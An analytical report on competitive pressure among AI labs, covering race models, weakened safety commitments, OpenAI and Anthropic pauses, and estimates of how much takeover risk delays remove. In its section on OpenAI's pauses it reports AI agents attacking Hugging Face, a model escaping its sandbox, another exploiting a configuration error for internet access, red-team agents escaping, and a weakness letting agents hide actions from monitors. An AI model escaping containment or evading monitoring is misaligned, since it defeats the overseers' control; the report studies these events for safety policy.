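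The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, people who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but that estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen the safe one, and it was only just statistically significant. In a simpler analysis, the estimate was weak and in the opposite direction.

The experiment shows that two ordinary people in a race will often take risks that leave both worse off, and it suggests that they copy each other. It can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because it had no comparison group without rivals. It also doesn't test shared danger, because a setback hurt only the winner. Firms have far more at stake than £2, they have boards, employees, regulators and reputations to consider, and their leaders can talk to one another. The 56% is therefore not an estimate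 of how often AI companies will cut corners.

### When safety pays

Competition can also push companies towards safety, since customers don't want a product that embarrasses or harms them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build it into their products. A travel agency, for instance, might use the model in a chatbot, which sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Such accidents cost the agency money and damage its reputation, so it has a reason to pay for extra safety training.

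In this model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But stronger competition can reduce total safety investment by shrinking the profits that pay for it. The company that supplies the AI model may invest too little because its safety work benefits every customer, while its negotiated fees recover only part of that value. Larger fines for accidents or a minimum safety standard would increase investment, though very strict rules might drive the supplier out of the market.

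Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI doesn't allow one firm to drive the others out. The model also has only one supplier, so nobody races to build it. The results therefore apply to failures frequent enough for customers to notice and for extra training data to reduce. Customers can notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but not whether a model would behave differently if it had a chance to take over. Market pressure probably encourages ordinary reliability much more than alignment audits.

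Liability could extend the incentive to rarer and larger harms. If the developer that caused a disaster had to pay for it, Tan's cancellation would no longer hold, because going first would leave the developer worse off than waiting. In his two-player model, the race stops being self-defeating once that liability reaches 2*D*, the combined loss of both players. Nobody could collect after a disaster that ended civilisation, but Tan replies that the threat of liability could still deter developers beforehand, since the same alignment failures could also cause smaller disasters that courts could still judge, and a developer can't know in advance which kind it will cause. He also suggests having the winner share the prize, which would reduce the reward for deploying first.

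### How belief in short timelines enters

None of these models includes a lab's forecast of when AGI will arrive, but such a forecast could change several of their quantities, including the size of the prize. People who expect AGI within a few years, followed by a short gap, may think whoever leads now will stay ahead for good. In Gan's model, if a head start counts for twice as much, three racing labs move to the maximum research share and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. If it counts for half as much, they cut that share to 8% and the chance falls to 49%. The same belief could increase enmity in the older two-team model, where a leader taking less than full precautions halves them when enmity doubles.

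A short gap also makes delay less useful. When Gan keeps the value of a head start fixed and shortens the full-speed period from 18 months to 12 or 9, labs again race at maximum speed. With 36 months, they use only 33% of their computing power for research. He assumes the same 75% total danger whatever the length, so each month of a shorter period is more dangerous. Slowing down then means spending longer at a very dangerous stage, which offsets part of the benefit of learning more about safety.

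Fear pushes labs the other way, toward pacing. The hazard is higher if AGI arrives before the safety research is ready, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. But rapid progress could also leave safety research further behind. In the earlier example, if safety progresses at a tenth of top speed instead of half, the hazard at which pacing becomes better for both firms rises from 3% to 5.4% a year.

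The prize for winning probably influences labs more dependably than fear does. It gives each lab a reason to speed up whatever the others do, while fear leads a lab to hold back mainly when it expects its rivals to notice and respond. Short timelines leave labs less time to build that confidence, and a few months of hidden progress would be a larger share of the time available.

Labs may also disagree about the danger. A lab that expects AGI soon and believes alignment is easy sees a large reward and little risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms face the same known hazard, so their result doesn't cover a worried firm with an unworried rival. If the rival keeps racing and the two are equally far along, the worried firm is in roughly the position Tan describes, where it faces the danger whether or not it slows down.

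## What have labs done when safety cost them speed?

In the race models, a lab cuts precautions when rivals are close behind and keeps them when it has a long lead or expects the others to slow down too. In 2025 and 2026, the leading AI companies weakened some of their written safety promises. But they also stopped or delayed their own work several times, which a simple race-to-the-bottom model would not predict.

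### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with a new model by 2025. One current tester called this "reckless". The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

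All three accounts link the change to OpenAI's race with competitors, but they base this on the timing rather than on anything OpenAI's managers said. Four days after the report, OpenAI gave a different reason for testing faster in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles its most dangerous models. It said that advances in reasoning had let it improve models with less new training, so it was releasing them more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, with deeper checks from time to time.

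That explanation is plausible for a small update to an already well-tested model, but weaker for a model with substantially new abilities. A few days would probably also be too short for the cycle of auditing, diagnosis and retraining that Anthropic proposed in *Putting up Bumpers*, so testers could find a serious fault too late to fix it before release.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In the same framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical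 model, it also promises safeguards during development, and says it will halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

The clause on rivals applies at both levels, and OpenAI attached conditions to it. The company must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then adjust its safeguards only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
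- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI wrote that the last condition was there "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It would partly prevent one. Two labs that both followed this rule could not lower each other's safety standards, because neither would go below the other's. But a third lab without such a rule could lower both labs' standards to just above its own.

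The condition about overall risk makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If a rival's model already helps people make a biological weapon, a second model that gives the same help may add little danger. But a second misaligned model adds a separate danger, because its developer could lose control of it whatever happens to the first.

### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's retreat is easier to assess, because the company published both the promise and its reasons for dropping it. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that divided models' abilities into levels and named the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic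 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in those circumstances. In October 2024 Anthropic restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

The company also relaxed smaller parts of the policy while the pledge was still in force. The October 2024 version extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, with the company saying that three months left teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. In May 2025 the company stopped requiring its current level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats it was guarding against did not justify the requirement. It did not mention competitors when explaining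 either change.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. In it, Anthropic described a collective action problem much like the one in the race models. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the pledge because of competitive pressure it expected, not because a rival had overtaken it during a pause.

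An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Competition was not the only reason, though. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment had become more subjective than the company would like. In version 3.0 it said it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It is hard for a company to follow a rule to stop at a certain point when nobody can say where that point is. But the same difficulty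 means that the pledge was closer than ever to restricting Anthropic when the company dropped it, so the timing fits both explanations.

The new policy still contains commitments to delay, which depend on what rivals do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
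|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that its own risk is contained | Protection at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
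| One rival has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These commitments do not cover the situation the race models describe, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would require it to wait. The definition may also matter soon, because METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, though compared with the company's own earlier pace rather than with 2018 to 2024.

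In exchange, Anthropic promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. These measures could make it embarrassing for the company to take a large risk, but they do not stop it from taking one. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some of them no longer give any lab's promises much weight.

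### OpenAI's two pauses

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed containment failures. In July 2026 its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it away from other systems. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says the company paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

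The second pause began about three weeks later. After a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and internal use of them. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public did not learn that the pause had ended until an announcement on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

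OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found. It said it had found no easy way for agents to both escape and hide their actions from its monitors. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

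The pause led OpenAI to discover real flaws. It was short partly because the repairs OpenAI announced were to containment and monitoring. Closing a gap in a sandbox usually takes less time than finding out why a model tries to leave it and training a model that doesn't.

Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead. OpenAI may have made a larger sacrifice in September, when it said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while its safety work continued (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). A company might also postpone a share sale for other reasons, such as an investigation or bad publicity.

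### Anthropic's longer delays

Anthropic has accepted longer delays than OpenAI. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei, who wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic began holding back this leading model in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. The two-team model partly reconciles these decisions, because in it a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead, and Anthropic seems to have been several months ahead.

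The second delay is harder to explain that way, because by then Amodei was describing a closer race. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Anthropic first wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

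*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12% and 23% of a lead over a Chinese one. It is less substantial as time for safety work. If each repair to a misaligned model takes four weeks, as in the earlier illustration, six weeks allows one and a half repairs.

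Anthropic also gave up speed by reassigning staff. It had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If they stay there, the moves will slow the company more than a six-week wait. Smaller-scale research continued, though, and will make up for some of the lost time.

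Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule does not apply to safety work.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides where capability research ends and safety research begins. The blog also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. The company released new versions of two of its models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

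The best evidence that the delay was real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. The company said in its risk factors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. The company also joined a major share index at the close that day, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares. The rise therefore does not show that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing.

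### Did rivals slow down too?

For a while in mid-August, all the frontier labs seemed to have slowed down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake. But he noted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down, whereas drivers know that the caution-flag rule binds everyone.

The labs' actions soon diverged. OpenAI's second pause began around 20 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. That site mostly reposts other people's material, so the claim needs confirmation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave the other's pause as a reason for its own.

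These releases show that a lab which pauses alone can expect competing products to keep coming, which is the situation Anthropic described when it gave up its pledge. They do not show that anyone sped up to exploit a rival's pause. A company finishes most of the work on a model long before announcing it, so Anthropic had almost certainly planned the September release before OpenAI stopped.

### Attempts to slow everyone at once

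Several people in the industry have tried to replace separate pauses with a common one. On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the industry to slow down enough for safety work to catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed, and Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company, ANI reported that month. The more hopeful race models rely on conditional promises of this kind. Altman made this one in less than a day, and it requires much less of OpenAI than slowing down would.

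The White House accord that six companies signed in September also provides for oversight by boards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. It acquired its first dates on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

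- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models' alignment.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its internal controls.
- By the same day, each "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying.

The companies choose and pay their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable. Neither the accord nor the dates limit the companies' speed.

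By the end of November Amodei had concluded that voluntary measures were not enough. In his second essay he proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wanted the law to stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless their safety had improved to match. The proposal most relevant to a short gap would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, a longer version of Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

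The most such a rule could slow development can be estimated from a simple case. Suppose each generation takes 60 days to build and no work on it can start until the previous model is available to help. Without a waiting period, a lab could build six generations in a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about five, a 60-day wait to three, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait. It would be largest when AI does most of the research, which is also when a gap is likely to be shortest.

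Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They proposed a shared limit on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as companies proved their safeguards at each level. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. They suggested measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's Pachocki conceded that labs calculate this differently, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies.

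The proposals met several objections. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would let a regulator set that threshold. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and a slowdown would reduce his company's chip sales. A court might also treat competitors as a cartel if they agreed among themselves to slow down, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

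The labs may also want a slowdown for financial reasons. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so a slower race would make it easier for investors to see how the labs will turn a profit. He may well be right, but a financial motive does not make the proposals less sincere or less useful. In the race models, a common rule is worth having because every lab does better under it than in an unrestrained race.

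Eleven weeks after the first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Some earlier laws do apply. According to GovAI, California, New York and the European Union have all drawn on the companies' safety frameworks in regulating frontier AI. In a document about its duties under the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, OpenAI states that its practices go further than the law currently requires. If that is correct, these laws can stop a company from abandoning its precautions altogether, but they do not require OpenAI to take more than it already does. OpenAI could also cut back to the legal minimum if a rival's conduct gave it a reason to.

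### Was competition the cause?

Labs have sometimes slowed down for safety, which contradicts a simple race to the bottom in which every lab drops any precaution that delays it. Anthropic gave up part of a lead in the spring, OpenAI stopped frontier training twice, and Anthropic then delayed a major model without an incident forcing it to. But this record gives little reason to think that labs will slow down as much as safety requires. OpenAI's pauses followed visible failures and lasted days or weeks. The longest training delay either company has announced is about six weeks so far, while Hobbhahn assumed a racing company would accept at most three months. Both companies have also rewritten their formal promises so that they can drop some obligations if a rival is careless.

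Someone who expects a short gap should find the reliance on incidents the most worrying part. An incident works as a warning only if it does limited harm and leaves enough time to respond. Both conditions held in the summer of 2026. If capabilities advance several generations in a year, a lab may get fewer minor incidents before a major one, and a model that hides its intentions well may not cause any minor ones.

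Competition clearly influenced some of these decisions, since Anthropic gave it as a reason, but how much is much less clear. Companies may also shorten tests because automated tools have improved, or drop a rule because nobody can measure what it refers to. Similarly, a lab might pause because it fears a catastrophe, but also because it fears regulators, lawsuits or its own employees. Shortly before Amodei's second essay, Axios reported that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

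Amodei thinks competition can improve safety. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi finds this mechanism credible but objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence. He thinks the standard Anthropic sets is still far too low to make up for that.

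Better records from inside the labs could separate these causes. The table gives four comparisons that would help.

| What to compare | If competition is the main cause | If other causes matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Length of testing before and after a rival's major release | Testing gets shorter when a rival catches up, and longer when the lead grows | Length depends on how much the new model differs from the last |
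| Reasons in internal records for setting or moving a date | Managers cite rivals' expected releases | Managers cite test results, costs or a shortage of chips |
| What longer tests find once a law requires them of everyone | Serious faults that the shorter tests had missed | Little that the shorter tests had not already found |
| Whether labs extend a pause when rivals pause too | They extend it | They resume once they have fixed the original fault |

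Evaluators inside the companies could collect most of this, including the planned and actual start dates of training runs, which would answer the complaint that nobody can check Anthropic's delay. The first two comparisons should follow the same lab over time, because a lab with a long lead may differ from its rivals in many other ways. Researchers comparing different companies could mistake the effect of a more cautious culture for the effect of a lead.

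In January 2027, Anthropic will have to decide whether its next model is safe enough to start training, which will be a small test of what a lab does when safety costs it speed. Anthropic will know by then whether OpenAI and Google have slowed down.

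## How much risk would extra time remove?

Anthropic's six-week delay is short by comparison with most published estimates of what extra time would achieve, which are for delays of a few months to a decade. All of these estimates are based on judgment rather than measurement.

### Greenblatt's five cases

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations that differ in how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover. With more political will, people have more time for safety work before AI becomes too capable to control.

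| Case | Who acts | Time or resources gained | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Governments, with strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| Plan B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work |
| Plan C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, from its lead over rivals | Alignment work, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
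| Plan D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of computing power | Getting useful research out of AI and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| Plan E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Trying to create more political will |

Greenblatt puts takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The 68-point difference is too large to attribute to time alone. Governments cooperate and spend heavily on safety under Plan A, while hardly anyone works on safety under Plan E, so even ten extra years might achieve little.

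Someone's overall risk estimate is the average of the risks in the five cases, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would therefore lower the estimate by 6.8 points. Greenblatt still concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. That is reasonable if Plan A is unlikely, or if few people can make it more likely.

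### A ten-year delay

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed description of a long delay. The group also calls the proposal "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation written as a story, not a forecast. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal is supposed to work. An American president concludes that the United States can't slow down while China races, and proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears and, being behind, would be happy with an enforced tie. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, both countries then declare their computing power and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs.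 After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal relies on controlling chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help to find the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would move these chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put its initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and say it might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

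The joint rules forbid rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that frontier training centres must publish their models' designs, training methods and alignment techniques, and that several companies in several countries should reach similar levels. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began. Without that provision, Kokotajlo expects that a renewed race would start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, and so would go much faster.

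The two countries let capabilities rise under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, then pause at AI about as good as the best human experts. Companies keep these systems in guarded data centres, where people and other companies' AI monitor them, and put huge numbers of copies to work on alignment. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

In the interview, Kokotajlo said he doesn't think a few months would be enough. A misaligned model might hide its faults, so developers lack quick and reliable feedback on their mistakes. He expects that they will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. Safety measures may also slow the training itself. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that a decade probably wouldn't be enough for humans alone. He finds it plausible that a billion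 aligned, human-level AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed could finish in a few years.

*AI 2040* gives a 5% to 20% chance that its plan, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. That is about twice Greenblatt's figure for a similar delay, although "total catastrophe" may include disasters other than a takeover.

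The low odds of a deal greatly reduce its effect on the overall risk estimate. Suppose the risk is 75% without a deal and 15% with one. A deal would then remove 60 percentage points of risk if it happened, but with a 5% to 20% chance of happening, it lowers the overall estimate by only 3 to 12 points.

### A smaller measure and its estimated effect

The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effect of a less ambitious policy, a government safety-case regime. The estimate comes from the worked example behind Gan's racing model, in which takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. Under the regime, outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and the government sets a limit on it. In the example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe to about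 40%.

Companies may not produce good safety cases unless a government requires them to. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* puts the chance that they will produce such cases at less than 20% if they build and use the first top-expert-dominating AI within four years. It also says that a company is unlikely to refrain from building such a system just because it cannot make the case.

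A safety case can stop being valid, too. In *AI 2040*, developers want models that learn new abilities after release, which would undermine any safety case based on studying a model before release. Chinese regulators consider such models acceptable, but American regulators do not. The dispute reaches the two countries' presidents, who agree to a ban only after bargaining and threats.

### What a month is worth in Gan's model

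Gan uses the fall from 75% to 40% to work out how much danger a month of safety research removes. In his model, research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, at a steady rate:

*S* = 0.086 × months of safety research.

The monthly hazard falls as that stock grows:

hazard = (danger of having the current model + danger per step of progress × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*).

The first danger is that a model already in use escapes control. This danger lasts as long as the model exists and is greater for more capable models. The second comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it disappears during a pause. Knowledge gained from research reduces both in the same proportion. One month of research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.92, six months by 0.60, 18 months by 0.21 and 48 months by 0.016.

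These figures assume that a company uses 5% of its computing power for safety. If it quadruples that share to 20%, it learns only 1.5 times as fast, so a year of research achieves as much as 18 months at the old rate. The gain is limited because half of the learning depends on time alone and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

The chance of catastrophe depends on the total hazard over the period:

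chance of catastrophe = 1 − *e*^(−total hazard).

At full speed the total is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Suppose companies stop capability research for a year as soon as they have an automated coder. They continue their safety research, and they have no more computing power at the end of the pause than at the start. The year of learning multiplies 1.39 by 0.36, leaving about 0.49. Keeping the existing model for that year adds about 0.02. The new total of 0.51 gives a 40% chance of catastrophe.

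The result matches the AI Futures Project's 40% because Gan chose the value 0.086 to produce it. That figure was the project's judgment about a regime of outside assessors, and Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would have the same effect. His model therefore can't independently confirm that a year would help that much. The table below applies his equations to the same kind of pause to show what the judgment would imply for other lengths.

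| Length of pause | Later hazard multiplied by | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75% |
| 3 months | 0.77 | 66% |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 57% |
| 12 months | 0.36 | 40% |
| 24 months | 0.13 | 18% |
| 48 months | 0.016 | 5% |

Each month in the first year removes about three percentage points of risk. In the third and fourth years, each month removes about half a point, because much less risk remains. By the same method, the two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C would lower the risk from 75% to between 69% and 48%. The one to three years in Plan B would lower it to between 40% and 8%.

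Ten years would leave a risk of about 3%, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 7% and Kokotajlo's of roughly 15%. The equations give such a low figure partly because they assume that enough research can remove almost any danger. If some faults remain hidden however long people look, as Kokotajlo fears, the risk would level off at a higher figure.

The value of a pause depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If research produces knowledge at three-quarters of Gan's rate, the risk is 86% at full speed and 60% with the 12-month pause. At one and a half times his rate, the figures are 51% and 15%. If research produces nothing, slower development only lengthens people's exposure to dangerous models.

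The reduction also depends on the starting risk. Gan's alternative case starts with a 25% risk at full speed. He assumes that the safety-case regime cuts the total hazard in the same proportion as before, which lowers the risk to 10%. The same policy then removes 15 percentage points instead of 35.

### When to pause

In Gan's main model, a pause works best early, because whatever researchers learn from weak models protects them against strong ones. Earlier objections in the debate over short gaps give reasons to doubt that assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates the best time to start a 12-month pause in an 18-month takeoff, depending on how much of the knowledge carries over. If all of it does, the best start is the beginning of the takeoff. If half does, the best start is month 2.1. If safety research also triples in productivity as models improve, the best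 start moves to month 9.2.

Companies can also pause too late. In Gan's equations, with computing power again held fixed during the pause, stopping after about month 16 of the 18 adds more danger than it removes, because the model is by then so capable that keeping it running is more dangerous than the extra knowledge can offset. The calculation assumes that companies keep running that model. They could avoid some of the danger by going back to an older one.

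### Why slowing down gains less time than stopping

Companies could give capability research less computing power instead of stopping it. In Gan's model, cutting its share of computing power from 50% to 25% delays top-expert-dominating AI by only 4.1 months, from 18 months to 22.1, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 66%.

The delay is short for two reasons. Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of computing power, so halving it slows research at a given level of AI ability by only about 29%. He also assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so six months after the cut, companies are again using as much for capability research as they were before it.

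Gaining years would require much deeper cuts. By Gan's formula, companies would have to reduce the share to about 3.4% to stretch 18 months to 36. One measure on Kokotajlo's list of smaller reforms would require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and leave 20% for research and development. Even if all of that 20% went to capability research, the rule would stretch the 18 months to about 23.5. That gain of about five and a half months is well below the one to three years in Greenblatt's Plan B.

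### Could people waste the extra time?

Alexander doubts that a pause would lower the risk very much. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he put the chance of catastrophe at 20% before he considered a pause realistic, and that he now thinks a pause has a 40% chance of happening. If a pause removed all the danger, his estimate should fall to 12%, but he keeps it close to 20%.

One of his reasons is that a pause is more likely in worlds that are already safer. If AI arrives slowly and with clear warning signs, people are more likely both to agree on a pause and to solve alignment. He also thinks a pause would help alignment research only a little and would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps by centuries.

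Yet he estimates that risk would be 20 percentage points lower with a strong, well-resourced alignment team that has years to work than with a weak, rushed one. These views are easiest to reconcile if much of the difference comes from the team's quality and resources, because a pause gives everyone time but doesn't make a company take safety seriously.

Governments might also use the time badly. A commenter on *AI 2040* imagined an American AI agency with 200 employees, some of whom joined because they worried about a data centre harming fish. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method, and other companies copy it. Months later, researchers suspect that the method makes models more likely to scheme, but by then it is widely used and the president is busy with other disputes. The commenter thought such regulation would slow algorithmic progress by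 at most a factor of two.

He would rather destroy many of the chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need, because governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. If the agreement later failed, he thought rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. One of the scenario's writers replied that this might be as good as their plan or better, but pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world where nobody else had many.

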